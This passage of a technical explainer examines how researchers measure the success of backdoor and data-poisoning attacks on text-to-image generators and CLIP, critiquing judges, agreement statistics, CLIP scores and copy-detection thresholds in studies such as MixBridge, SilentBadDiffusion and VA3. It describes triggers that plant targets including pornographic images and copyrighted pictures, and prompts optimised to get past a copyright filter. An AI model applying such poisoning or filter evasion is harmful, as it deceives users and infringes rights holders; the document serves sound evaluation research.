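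The attacked model's success rates were between 97.8% and 100% for scenes, objects and styles, but only 76–77% for actions. In the action tests, the trigger was in the word "pointing", and the attacker wanted the two things in the picture to touch or interact instead. The paper concludes that actions are harder to manipulate than objects. This is plausible, because BLIP also classified the whole-scene attack as almost always successful. But recognising how two things interact may be harder for BLIP than recognising a scene, so some of the 23–24% counted as failures could be BLIP's mistakes. People could settle this by checking the images that BLIP classified as failures.

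*BlackMirror*, also from 2026, uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to detect backdoors instead of scoring attacks. It lists the objects in the prompt and in the image, then looks for objects that appear without being requested and requested objects that are missing. These mismatches correspond to the targeted and untargeted rules, except that the detector is not given the target in advance. To reduce mistakes in listing the image's objects, it runs the model several times and keeps only objects that appear in at least half the lists.

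A mismatch in one image is weak evidence, because ordinary generators also add trees that nobody asked for. The program therefore removes other objects from the prompt, generates more images and asks of each one, "Does the image contain [object]?" It doesn't simply count the answers. It takes the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, and turns them into a probability:

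$$s=\frac{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}+e^{l_{\text{no}}}}$$

The score for an unexpected object is the average of $s$ over the images, and the score for a missing object is the average of $1-s$. The program flags the prompt if the highest score is above a threshold.

An average probability differs from a success rate. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for each of ten images, the average is 0.6, but counting "yes" answers would give a success rate of 100%. Probabilities preserve information about doubtful images, but 0.6 can be read as the target being present 60% of the time only if someone has checked the model's probabilities against real outcomes.

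### GPT-4o as the judge

Lin and colleagues wanted one method for all types of target that change only part of a picture, and in 2025 they chose OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each image from a triggered prompt, they give GPT-4o the prompt, the trigger, the target and a worked example. A single request then covers all the steps:

1. GPT-4o writes one question about the target, such as "Does this image contain any cat?", and answers it from the image. "Yes" scores 1 and "No" scores 0. The average of these scores over all images is the attack success rate.
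2. GPT-4o lists the objects and details in the prompt, leaving out the trigger and whatever the attack is supposed to change.
3. It turns each item on the list into a yes-or-no question and answers it.
4. It calculates the share of "yes" answers, which measures content preservation.

Suppose the prompt is "A young man holding a cat on the street" and the attack is meant to replace the cat. The list is then "man", "young man" and "street". If the image shows an old man on a street, the answers are yes, no and yes, and content preservation is 2/3.

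For prompts without a trigger, GPT-4o does the same with everything in the prompt to measure clean performance. "Three black dogs running on the beach" becomes "dog", "three dogs", "three black dogs" and "beach". An image of three brown dogs with no beach gets two "yes" answers out of four, or 50%.

These questions overlap, so when a prompt describes its main object in detail, the score penalises that object's absence several times. If the model draws three black cats on a beach, the number, colour and place are right, but the image scores 25% because three of the four questions are about dogs. An image with one white dog and no beach would also score 25%, although only the animal is right.

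The attack success question does not have this problem, but it only checks whether the attacker's target appears. An image with both a dog and a cat therefore counts as a complete success for an attack that was supposed to replace the dog with a cat. GPT-4o's prompt also includes the attacker's goal, which might make it more likely to report a cat when a shape is unclear. A researcher could test this by asking the same question about a clean model's images, but the benchmark's main results don't include such a baseline. GPT-4o returns its questions and answers along with the scores, so a person can check individual decisions.

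Lin and colleagues compared GPT-4o with an image classifier, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photos. They counted an image as a success if the classifier gave it any ImageNet label that fit the target, such as one of the different kinds of cat. The classifier tends to miss targets in busy scenes, because a picture of a cat in an umbrella may get the label "umbrella". In their object-replacement test, it recognised the requested dog in only about half of the images from prompts without a trigger, and it gave one attack a success rate of 37%, compared with 61% from GPT-4o. The low recognition rate for ordinary dogs suggests that the classifier missed many successes, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's figure was right.

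### What 91.2% agreement with people means

Researchers usually check an automatic judge by comparing its decisions with people's. Kakebayashi and Mori reported at the NDSS security conference in 2026 that their zero-shot CLIP classifier agreed with human inspection 91.2% of the time (*Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*). They poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL with English captions, using four pairs of concepts such as dog and cat, and tested prompts in ten languages. They generated 1,000 images for each condition.

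On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack had a higher success rate in all nine other languages than in English. In Indonesian and Japanese, the rate was above 50% with 250 poison samples. Kakebayashi and Mori found that the success rate rose with a language's distance from English (a correlation of 0.86), and they traced the higher rates to the text encoder. After they trained the encoder on a million Indonesian examples, the Indonesian success rate with 100 poison samples fell from 29.8% to 0.8%. The same treatment for Japanese reduced the rate from 24.9% to 1.2%.

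A generator may draw the wrong animal simply because it doesn't understand the prompt, so the baseline is particularly important here. Kakebayashi and Mori left out combinations of language and concept that the clean models failed to generate. This removes the worst cases, but a Japanese prompt that a clean model gets right three times out of four could stay in the study, with a baseline of 25% under an untargeted rule. Their diagram shows the target as a success and the requested concept as a failure, but they don't say how a third animal would count. Their charts start at zero poison samples, so readers can compare each language with its own starting point.

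The 91.2% means that CLIP and people disagreed about 8.8% of the images. It doesn't show who saw more successes. Kakebayashi and Mori don't say how many images people checked or give the two kinds of disagreement separately. Suppose people checked 1,000 images from a weak attack and found 50 successes, a true rate of 5%. The results might look like this:

| | CLIP: success | CLIP: failure |
|---|---|---|
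| **People: success** | 50 | 0 |
| **People: failure** | 88 | 862 |

CLIP and people agree on 50 + 862 = 912 images, or 91.2%. But CLIP counts 138 successes, so it reports a rate of 13.8%, almost three times the true one. Other judges with the same agreement would give very different results:

| Judge | Successes found | Successes missed | False successes | Reported rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
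| Lenient (as above) | 50 | 0 | 88 | 13.8% | 91.2% |
| Errors in both directions | 6 | 44 | 44 | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Always wrong about success | 0 | 50 | 38 | 3.8% | 91.2% |

The second judge reports exactly the right success rate, although 44 of the 50 successes it reports are false. The third reports nearly the right rate without correctly identifying any successes. A judge that always answered "failure" would have 95% agreement, higher than all of them.

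When success is rare, most of the agreement comes from easy failures. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that allows for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side assigns the label "success". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is about 0.49 for the lenient judge, 0.07 for the second and slightly below 0 for the third. A kappa near 0 shows that a judge is useless, but kappa does not show whether a judge's success rate is too high or too low. Readers can tell that only if the paper reports all four cells of the table.

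Most of the disagreement may come from successes that CLIP missed, which would make the reported rates too low. With 100 poison samples in English, CLIP classified only 0.8% of the study's images as successes. Nearly all the images in that condition must have been failures, so CLIP can't have mistaken many more than 0.8% of failures for successes there. If it was equally strict elsewhere, missed successes would have to account for most of the disagreement. This would fit Nightshade's results, where people also counted more successes than CLIP did. The inference is uncertain because stronger attacks may produce more ambiguous images and therefore more false successes.

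With the four cells, a researcher can correct the rate for both kinds of error. Let $h$ be the share of true successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the judge reports a rate $r$, the true rate is

$$p=\frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

For the lenient judge, $h$ is 1 and $f$ is 88/950, or 9.3%, so the formula corrects its 13.8% back to 5%. When $h$ is 1 and $f$ is the baseline rate, the formula is the same as the baseline correction above, so that correction assumes the judge never misses a success.

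Nightshade's figures suggest that this assumption can be wrong. The baseline correction lowered CLIP's success rate from 77% to 75%, further from the 82% that people gave. If the people were right and CLIP wrongly counted 8% of failures as successes, then CLIP recognised about 92% of the true successes with 500 poison samples and about 94% with 1,000. Dividing by $h-f$ instead of $1-f$ would raise the corrected rate above 77%. These error rates apply only to images like those that people checked, so they need to be measured again for each new attack, generator or target.

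## Similarity between the generated image and a description of the target

A judge gives each image only a yes or a no. If the attacker's target is easy to describe, a researcher can instead measure how closely each image matches the description. Researchers usually use CLIP for this, because it embeds images and text in the same space.

### One space for images and texts

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions, so the cosine formula can compare a picture with a sentence. Training makes the comparison meaningful. CLIP's developers used 400 million captioned images from the internet, according to *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoning attacks on CLIP. For each batch of captioned images, training raises every image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions. As a result,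 the embeddings of a cat photo and the words "a photo of a cat" point in similar directions.

The target CLIP score is the cosine similarity between an image from a triggered prompt and a text describing the target:

$$\mathrm{TCS}=\cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{triggered}}),\ \mathrm{CLIP}(y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Researchers average the cosine similarity over many images and often multiply it by 100, so 0.25 appears as 25. Outside security research, this measure is usually called CLIPScore.

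The target text depends on the attack. For an attack meant to replace the whole scene, the target text is a fixed sentence such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". For an attack meant to replace a dog with a cat, it is the user's prompt with "dog" changed to "cat". An image of a dog in an umbrella already matches most of "a cat in an umbrella", so attacks of the second kind start from a higher score than attacks of the first, even if they have no effect.

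The benign CLIP score compares an image with the user's original prompt, but papers differ on which image to use. Lin and colleagues use an image generated without the trigger, so their score measures clean performance. Zhai and colleagues use an image generated with the trigger, so their score measures how much of the original prompt the image still reflects.

| Score | Image comes from | Text | Attacker wants |
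|---|---|---|---|
| Target CLIP score | Triggered prompt | Target description | High |
| Benign CLIP score (Lin and colleagues) | Prompt without the trigger | The same prompt | High |
| Benign CLIP score (Zhai and colleagues) | Triggered prompt | Original prompt without the trigger | Low |

A fall in the benign score is therefore bad for the attacker in one paper and good in the other. Even under the second definition, the attacker may not want the lowest possible score, because an attack meant to replace only the dog should leave the umbrella in the image.

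### Three scores in *Rickrolling the Artist*

Of the three similarity measures that Struppek and colleagues used in 2022, two compare only the embeddings of prompts, before any image exists.

One of these is a z-score, which measures how alike different prompts become once they contain the trigger:

$$z=\frac{\mu\big[\cos(\tilde E(v\oplus t),\tilde E(w\oplus t))\big]-\mu\big[\cos(\tilde E(v),\tilde E(w))\big]}{\sigma^2\big[\cos(\tilde E(v),\tilde E(w))\big]}$$

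Here $\tilde E$ is the backdoored text encoder, $v$ and $w$ are two different prompts, and $v\oplus t$ is $v$ with the trigger $t$ inserted. $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over pairs of prompts. If the backdoor works, adding the trigger gives a prompt about boats and a prompt about pizza almost the same embedding, so the first mean is close to 1.

This formula, as printed, divides by the variance, whereas an ordinary z-score divides by the standard deviation. Suppose ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and triggered prompts average 0.95. Dividing the difference of 0.65 by the standard deviation gives 8.1, while dividing it by the variance (0.0064) gives 102. Struppek and colleagues report 101.94 for their standard attack, which a reader could mistake for 102 standard deviations. Dividing by the variance also makes the result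 depend on units. Expressing the similarities as percentages would leave the 8.1 unchanged but reduce the 102 to about 1.

The other text-only measure is the average similarity between triggered prompts and the target text. It was 0.22 for the clean encoder and 0.89 for the standard attack. The attack's training maximises this quantity on other prompts, so a high value mainly confirms that the training worked.

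When Struppek and colleagues used more poisoned samples, the z-score rose until about 3,200 samples, but the similarity to the target text barely changed. The two can differ because the z-score compares triggered prompts with each other, not with the target. If two prompts each have a similarity of 0.89 to the target and their remaining differences from it are unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.89² ≈ 0.79. If they differ from the target in exactly the same way, it is 1. More samples probably made the triggered prompts more uniform without bringing them closer to the target, so the higher z-score does not show that the images improved.

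The z-score can also rise because the encoder has broken down. When the team removed the part of training that protects ordinary prompts, the z-score jumped to 525 and the similarity to the target text reached 0.99. But ordinary prompts had a similarity of only 0.27 to their correct embeddings, close to the 0.22 between an average prompt and the target. The encoder was apparently mapping every prompt to the target, with or without the trigger. If so, the embeddings of ordinary prompts had become almost identical, and the tiny variance in the denominator inflated the z-score.

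The third measure is the target CLIP score, calculated with an unmodified CLIP model. It sometimes conflicted with the text-only measures. With long, elaborate target descriptions, the triggered prompts were less similar to the target text than with short ones, but the generated images had higher target CLIP scores.

### What counts as a high score

Even a very good match between an image and a text usually scores only about 30 out of 100, and unrelated pairs don't score 0. CLIP's training rewards the model for placing an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, so a good match doesn't have to score near 100. Image embeddings and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate regions of the embedding space. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists this separation among CLIP's known properties.

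Struppek and colleagues varied how heavily they weighted the backdoor during training and measured the average similarity scores for five targets. Their results included both ends of the range.

| Weight of the backdoor in training | Triggered prompts' similarity to target text | Target CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no backdoor) | 0.26 | 15.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 18.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.71 | 28.02 |
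| 0.01 | 0.77 | 29.63 |
| 0.1 (standard attack) | 0.89 | 30.79 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 31.54 |
| Clean model given the target text | n/a | 30.31 |

A score of 15.69 is more than half of 30.31, but it comes from a model with no backdoor at all. One way to make the scores easier to read is to place them between the two reference points:

$$\frac{\mathrm{TCS}-\mathrm{TCS}_{\text{no backdoor}}}{\mathrm{TCS}_{\text{target text}}-\mathrm{TCS}_{\text{no backdoor}}}$$

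A score of 18.99 is then 23% of the way to the clean model's result, and 28.02 is 84% of the way. The standard attack reaches 103%, but this doesn't mean that the backdoor works better than asking for the target openly, because the clean model's score is an average over 35 targets, and Struppek and colleagues found that scores vary with the choice of targets.

Researchers have to measure the reference points again for each type of target and each version of CLIP. In *Tuning Just Enough*, the 2026 study of Stable Diffusion 3, the clean model's baseline is 30.61 for whole scenes, 26.77 for objects, 23.18 for actions and 19.85 for styles. The paper doesn't say which prompts produced these baselines, but 30.61 is high enough that the clean model must have received the target text, at least for whole scenes. A score of 23 would therefore be excellent for an action and poor for a scene.

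Reference points can also expose possible mistakes. The same paper reports that the clean model's images of ordinary captions score only 15.03 against those captions. Struppek and colleagues got about the same score for images unrelated to the text, while Lin and colleagues got about 27 for most of their models on ordinary captions. The low score may come from mismatched images and captions or from a different calculation.

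### How a small gap becomes a confident verdict

Some researchers compare an image with several texts and convert the scores into percentages. Yao and colleagues did this with CLIPDraw, a program that draws a picture by adjusting lines to increase its CLIP similarity to a prompt. With an unpoisoned CLIP model and the prompt "a photo of a cat", the result scored 25.42 for "cat" and 24.03 for "boat". The softmax function turns these scores into shares of 100%:

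$$p_{\text{cat}}=\frac{e^{25.42}}{e^{25.42}+e^{24.03}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.39}}\approx 0.80$$

The paper reports 80.16% for "cat" and 19.84% for "boat", but the cosine similarities are nearly equal, at 0.2542 and 0.2403. Applying the softmax to them directly would give "cat" only 50.3%. Most of the gap between the percentages comes from multiplying the cosines by 100 before the softmax, as is usual with CLIP.

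A larger gap between the two scores brings the probability of the higher-scoring label close to 100%. With a backdoored CLIP model and a trigger sentence after the prompt, the scores were 21.33 for "cat" and 28.26 for "boat", so the softmax gives "boat" 99.9%, which the paper rounds to 100%.

The softmax always divides 100% among the texts on the list, even if the picture shows a teapot, so these percentages are not the probability that the picture shows a cat or a boat. They also depend on which texts are listed. If the researcher added "kitten" and it also scored 25.42, the share for "cat" would drop from 80% to 44% for the same picture. With the original list, a classifier that picks the highest score would label the picture "cat" and discard how close the score for "boat" was.

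### Why an average score is not a success rate

Like average pixel error, an average CLIP score doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. With Struppek and colleagues' reference points, an attack that fully succeeds on half of the images and has no effect on the rest would average (30.31 + 15.69)/2 = 23. An attack that puts a faint version of the target into every image could have the same average.

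A threshold would turn the scores into a success rate, but a suitable value is hard to choose. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) counts a concept as present if the cosine similarity is above 0.15. In Struppek and colleagues' study, images from a model with no backdoor had an average similarity of 0.157 to the target text, so a threshold of 0.15 would probably count more than half of them as successes. The two studies may also have used different versions of CLIP.

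Comparing an image's similarity to two texts avoids the need for a threshold. A researcher can use the two scores that Zhai and colleagues define to count how often the triggered image is closer to the target text than to the original prompt. This gives a success rate, but the rate counts a tiny gap as much as a large one. The method also depends on CLIP being able to tell the two texts apart.

### Details that CLIP misses

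Kang and colleagues argue that some of CLIP's mistakes follow from using a single cosine. They show that, in an idealised version of CLIP's space, the embedding of an image with two objects must be a mixture of the two objects' embeddings. If the embeddings for a cat and a dog are at right angles, the mixture has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each. You can't tell from the mixture whether the picture shows a cat beside a dog or one animal that is half cat and half dog. The 2024 study of blended concepts found that Stable Diffusion-style generators can produce both kinds of picture, such as a fusion of armour and a spider, or a scene with both a candle and a pool.

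 The target score for "cat" could therefore be similar for two quite different failures.

Colours and positions cause the same difficulty. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives the example of a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle. CLIP often fails to distinguish the correct description from "an orange triangle and a blue square", which contains the same words. Kang and colleagues prove that no space of this kind can represent basic content correctly and also handle such pairings, spatial relations or negation. The proof concerns a simplified world, so it doesn't show how large the errors are in practice, but more recent tests suggest that the errors matter. *WeGenBench* (2026) found that CLIPScore stayed high when a generator swapped the colours of two subjects, and *Setting the Stage* (2025) found the same when the right objects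 were in the wrong places.

CLIP's training data helps explain why it also handles numbers poorly. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that caption writers count small groups but call larger ones "several" or "a group of". CLIP also only has to learn enough to pick the right caption from a batch, so it can ignore the rest of the sentence. The same study found that CLIP ignores negation, since it got negated descriptions right almost exactly when it got the plain versions wrong. A target CLIP score is therefore a poor test of attacks that remove an object or change the number of objects, such as Lin and colleagues' attack that turns "dog" into "three dogs".

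The similarity score is also weak at detecting actions. In *Tuning Just Enough*, the attack on actions had an average score of 23.19, against a baseline of 23.18, while the question-answering judge detected the target action in only 76% of the images. The score did not reflect the attack's failures if the baseline comes from the target text, or its successes if the baseline comes from the original prompts.

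CLIP scores can also be unreliable for small or unusual targets. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) argues that CLIP captures local details poorly because one embedding has to summarise the whole image, which would make it harder to measure the success of an attack that adds a small logo. For rare objects, *MV-RAG* (2025) found that CLIP gave nearly the same score to the specific name and the general category, so an attack meant to produce a rare breed of dog could score almost as well by producing any dog.

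These errors leave CLIPScore only weakly correlated with human ratings. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.168, 0.300 and 0.057 on three benchmarks, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The paper's own method, which asks a vision-language model questions about the image, reached 0.720, 0.780 and 0.667. In *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether images reflect factual knowledge, CLIPScore's correlation with human judgements was slightly negative for formal science.

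These benchmarks use detailed prompts, so the low correlations don't mean that CLIP can't distinguish a picture of Rick Astley from one of boats on a lake. The CLIP score is most useful for attacks that replace the whole scene, where successes and failures score about 15 points apart. For a change in number, colour or action, asking a model about that detail is a better test, but the result depends on how the answers are scored. Ramos and colleagues found that counting "yes" as the correct answer to every question gave the right result only 19% of the time on descriptions containing a negation. Accuracy rose to 88% when the model answered each question twice, once from the image and once from the description, and the score was based on whether the answers agreed.

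## Similarity between the generated image and a target image

When the target is a particular painting, face or logo, a short description can't specify it, so a researcher can compare the generated image with a picture of the target. The comparison uses embeddings instead of pixels, so a slightly shifted or recoloured copy can still score well.

### From two images to one number

The calculation has five steps:

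1. Resize and crop both images to the size that the encoder expects, often 224×224 pixels, and put their pixel values on the same scale.
2. Run both images through the same encoder to get two embeddings, $u$ for the generated image and $v$ for the target.
3. Divide each embedding by its length, so that both have length 1.
4. Multiply the two embeddings entry by entry and add up the results. Because both lengths are now 1, the sum is the cosine similarity.
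5. Repeat this for every generated image, then either average the similarities or count how many exceed a threshold $\delta$.

For $N$ generated images, this gives

$$s_i=\frac{u_i}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad \text{average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i>\delta]$$

As with pixel error, the average similarity and the success rate can rank two attacks differently. Suppose one attack produces four images with similarities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90, and another produces four with 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54. The first attack has the higher average (0.55 against 0.525), but with a threshold of 0.5, its success rate is 50% and the second attack's is 100%.

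### Same kind of content, same object or same image

A similarity score can stand for at least three different questions.

| Question | What should count as a success | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same kind of content? | Any cat, if the target is a photo of a cat | Whole images, with an encoder such as CLIP |
| Is it the same object or logo? | The attacker's logo on a mug, a wall or a shirt | Only the part of the image that shows the object, with an encoder such as DINO |
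| Is it the same image? | The target painting, perhaps cropped or recoloured | Whole images, with a copy detector such as SSCD |

A cosine similarity of 0.7 isn't enough to determine whether the generated image shows the same kind of object as the target, shows the same object, or is the same image. If the target is a photo of the attacker's cat on a sofa, someone else's cat on another sofa is the same kind of object, the attacker's cat in a garden is the same object, and a mirrored version of the photo is the same image.

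Even an encoder built for copy detection can give high similarity scores to images that are not copies. In 2026, *MONET* used SSCD to remove near-duplicates from its dataset and found false matches among images made from a shared template, including pairs with similarities above 0.9.

### MixBridge's threshold of 0.7

*MixBridge* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) backdoors models that take an image as input instead of a prompt. One model turns a blurry 32×32 photo of a face into a sharp 128×128 one, and another fills in missing parts of a photo. The trigger is a small patch in the input. The paper plants up to three backdoors at once, which replace the output with a particular person's face, a pornographic photo and a pornographic cartoon, respectively. Each backdoor has ten possible target images.

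Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the CLIP embeddings of the generated image and the target image have a cosine similarity above 0.7. They state this threshold only in an appendix and give no reason for it. They call the similarity a "CLIP score", although it compares two images rather than an image and a text.

The baseline is the average similarity between the unattacked models' outputs and the targets, which is 0.58 for the face model and 0.45 for the other. The face model's baseline may be higher because its outputs and the targets all show people. None of the unattacked models' outputs exceeds the threshold of 0.7, so exceeding it is good evidence that the backdoor affected the output, but it doesn't show that the output is a copy of the target.

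Many results for attacked models are close to the threshold, and the table gives some of these for the face model. MixBridge combines several networks that the team first trained separately, one for each task, while the "single network" learned all its tasks together.

| Model and its backdoors | Target measured | Average similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all three | Face | 0.731 | 68.7% |
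| Single network, face and cartoon | Cartoon | 0.720 | 70.3% |
| Single network, photo and cartoon | Cartoon | 0.748 | 61.4% |
| MixBridge without weight balancing, face and cartoon | Face | 0.762 | 90.3% |
| Full MixBridge, all three | Face | 0.871 | 97.8% |

Of the two cartoon results, the one with the higher average similarity has the lower success rate, as with the invented attacks above. The 90.3% success rate could also change a lot with a different threshold. If the similarities follow a bell curve, an average of 0.762 with 90.3% above 0.7 implies a standard deviation of about 0.048. The success rate would then be about 60% with a threshold of 0.75 and about 22% with one of 0.8.

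For stronger attacks, the threshold hides improvements instead. In a test with only the face backdoor, the success rate rose only from 98.3% to 100% when the share of poisoned training images increased from 10% to 90%. But the copies became much closer to the target, with average similarity rising from 0.862 to 0.952 and pixel error falling from 0.0110 to 0.0008. Qin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack is not sensitive to the poison rate.

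The paper's main tables also average over all three targets, even for models with fewer backdoors, which can make an effective attack look weak. A MixBridge model with only the face backdoor had a 99.49% success rate for the face, but its listed success rate is 33.17% because the average includes zeros for the other two targets.

### SilentBadDiffusion's two measures

Wang and colleagues' SilentBadDiffusion attack splits a protected picture into elements and leads the trained model to reassemble them. The attacker wants a copy of the picture, so the team measured success with SSCD, which they chose after comparing it with CLIP and DINO. They counted a generated image as a success if its similarity to the protected picture was above 0.5.

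Their main measure, the copyright infringement rate (CIR), is the share of 100 images from the same trigger prompt that pass. For images $x_1,\dots,x_{100}$ and a protected picture $x^t$, it is

$$\mathrm{CIR}(x^t)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbb{1}\left[F(x_i,x^t)>0.5\right]$$

$F$ is the SSCD similarity. The final rate is the average over 20 runs of the whole attack, each with a different protected picture and a newly trained model.

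The second measure, the first-attack epoch (FAE), is the first epoch $e$ (pass through the training data) at which at least one of nine images succeeds:

$$\mathrm{FAE}(x^t)=\min\left\{e:\max_{1\le j\le 9}F(x_{e,j},x^t)>0.5\right\}$$

A high infringement rate and a low first-attack epoch both indicate a strong attack.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to test two situations. In the first, the protected picture and the 842 clean training images all came from a Pokémon collection. In the second, the protected picture was made with Midjourney, and the clean training images were 3,000 images from the web. The poisoning ratio is the share of the final training set that is poison.

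| Measure | 5% poison | 10% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIR, Pokémon | 9.14% | 32.85% | 37.28% |
| CIR, Midjourney | 17.14% | 47.61% | 55.24% |
| FAE, Pokémon | 61.36 | 51.06 | 44.53 |
| FAE, Midjourney | 49.62 | 35.57 | 32.08 |

The six infringement rates can't be exact averages over 20 pictures with 100 images each, because those averages would be multiples of 0.05%. All six would fit 21 pictures if the team rounded some rates and truncated others. Using 21 pictures instead of 20 would hardly change the conclusions.

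The epochs at which attacks first succeeded are harder to compare, because an epoch includes more images when the dataset is larger. At a 10% ratio, the Midjourney attacks first succeeded after about 36 epochs and the Pokémon attacks after about 51. But measured by training images processed, counting repeats, the Pokémon attacks succeeded sooner, after fewer than 50,000 images compared with nearly 120,000 for Midjourney.

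### How the rate falls in a larger dataset

Wang and colleagues also kept the number of poison images fixed, at an average of 118 per protected picture, and added more clean data. The pictures under attack were again from Midjourney.

| Clean images | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning ratio | 2.34% | 1.19% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| CIR | 25.17% | 15.67% | 4.62% | 1.13% |

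Surprisingly, the infringement rate was higher with 5,000 clean images (25.17%) than in the earlier test with 3,000 (17.14%), even though the earlier test used more poison images, about 150. The clean images came from different datasets, which may account for some of the difference. A larger dataset also means more training steps per epoch. The poisoning ratio alone therefore doesn't predict the infringement rate.

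With 60,000 clean images, an attacker who generates 100 images would get an average of 1.13 that pass. Wang and colleagues present this as a realistic threat, since the attacker may need only one image for a lawsuit. But the average doesn't show how many attackers would get at least one. If each protected picture had a 1.13% rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 images would be 1 − 0.9887¹⁰⁰ ≈ 68%. If one of the 20 pictures had a 22.6% rate and the others had 0%, the average would be the same, but 19 of the 20 attackers would get no passing images.

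Attacks of this kind appear to work much better on some pictures than on others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that a related attack, which hides a copyrighted image's style in an innocent-looking picture, failed when the copyrighted image had a simpler layout. *ME* tried SilentBadDiffusion on collections of emoji, Naruto cartoons and bird photos, and found that many of the images were unsuitable as targets because some elements were too large to hide in a poison image and others were too small for the attack to succeed.

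This variation also makes the averages less precise, because images of the same protected picture tend to succeed or fail together. With 2,000 independent images, a rate of 47.61% would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But if the rates for individual pictures had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 20 pictures would have a standard error of 30/√20 ≈ 6.7 points.

*ME* reports results for the original attack with the same SSCD threshold but only ten protected pictures. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the infringement rate was 14.55% for Pokémon and 29.83% for Midjourney, compared with 32.85% and 47.61% in the original study. Each gap is about 18 points, or about one and a half standard errors given a standard deviation of 30 points between pictures, so the choice of pictures could explain it. The studies also used different clean data for the Midjourney attacks. Publishing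 a rate for each picture would make such differences easier to interpret.

The two measures can also rank results differently. At a 15% ratio on Pokémon, *ME* has less than half the original infringement rate (16.15% against 37.28%), but its first success comes earlier, at epoch 28.66 instead of 44.53.

Attacks that never succeed cause another problem for the first-attack epoch. *ME* trains for 100 epochs and reports an average of 100.00 when every attack fails. With only six poison images, its improved attack has an infringement rate of 0.23% and an average first-attack epoch of 84. If eight out of ten attacks failed and the other two first succeeded at epoch 20, the average would be 84 even though no attack first succeeded near that epoch. A paper could avoid this by reporting the share of attacks that ever succeed and the average first-attack epoch for those alone.

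### One threshold for all targets or one for each

Using a fixed threshold means assuming that the same similarity score means the same thing for every target. Pizzi and colleagues tried to bring SSCD closer to meeting this assumption by adding a training term that encourages consistent separation between embeddings. But Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) found in *VA3* that the scores of infringing images still differed greatly from one protected picture to another, so they set a separate threshold for each picture.

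One study tried to get copies past a copyright filter by prompting a model repeatedly, without poisoning it for that purpose. For each protected picture, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, one with the picture in its training data and one without. They generated images from the picture's original caption, with each image equally likely to come from either version. They then measured each image's SSCD similarity to the picture and used the median similarity as the threshold for counting an image as a copy. This makes sense if the version trained on the picture nearly always copies it, because about half the images are then copies. The similarities did form two fairly distinct groups.

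This rule can disagree with a fixed threshold of 0.5, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Suppose picture A is a detailed painting that the generator copies imperfectly, and picture B is a simple cartoon that has a white background and resembles many other cartoons.

| Protected picture | Similarities of non-copies | Similarities of copies | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08, 0.11, 0.14 | 0.41, 0.44, 0.47 | 0.275 |
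| B | 0.51, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.78, 0.83, 0.88 | 0.67 |

The fixed threshold rejects all six images of A, including the copies, and accepts all six of B, including the non-copies. The medians correctly separate copies from non-copies for both pictures. Both rules give an overall success rate of 50%, even though they classify half the images differently.

The median works as a threshold in this example because half the images are copies. If an attack failed completely and every image were unrelated to the target, half of them would still be above the median, and about half would be below it even if every image were a near-perfect copy. This is why the original captions in *VA3* have infringement rates of 47.00% for Pokémon pictures and 49.64% for photos from the web. Those rates follow almost entirely from where the threshold is, and don't measure how well the captions produce copies.

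The threshold is more informative when researchers apply it to other prompts. For the Pokémon pictures, prompts from a tool that describes an image in keywords had a rate of 26.92%, and prompts from an automatic search had a rate of 7.80%. But the choice of percentile affects the rate here too. For a prompt that Li and colleagues optimised to get past the filter, the rate was 22.56% with the threshold at the 45th percentile, 12.88% at the median and 8.08% at the 55th percentile.

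The paper also tries fitting two bell curves to the similarities and placing the threshold halfway between their centres. This requires two distinct groups, but copies don't have to make up exactly half the images. Five graduate students also labelled images for two of the pictures. The paper gives the overall infringement rates from their labels but not how often the labels agreed with the thresholds, so they don't show which threshold is best.

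For a poisoning attack, a researcher could set each target's threshold at the 99th percentile of similarity between the target and a clean model's images. About 1% of the clean model's images would then count as successes for every target, so a failed attack would no longer appear to succeed half the time. Estimating that percentile well would take many more than 100 clean images. Exceeding the threshold would show only that an image is unusually similar to the target, so for a copyright claim someone would still have to check that the images near the threshold are copies.

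### Finding a logo inside a larger image

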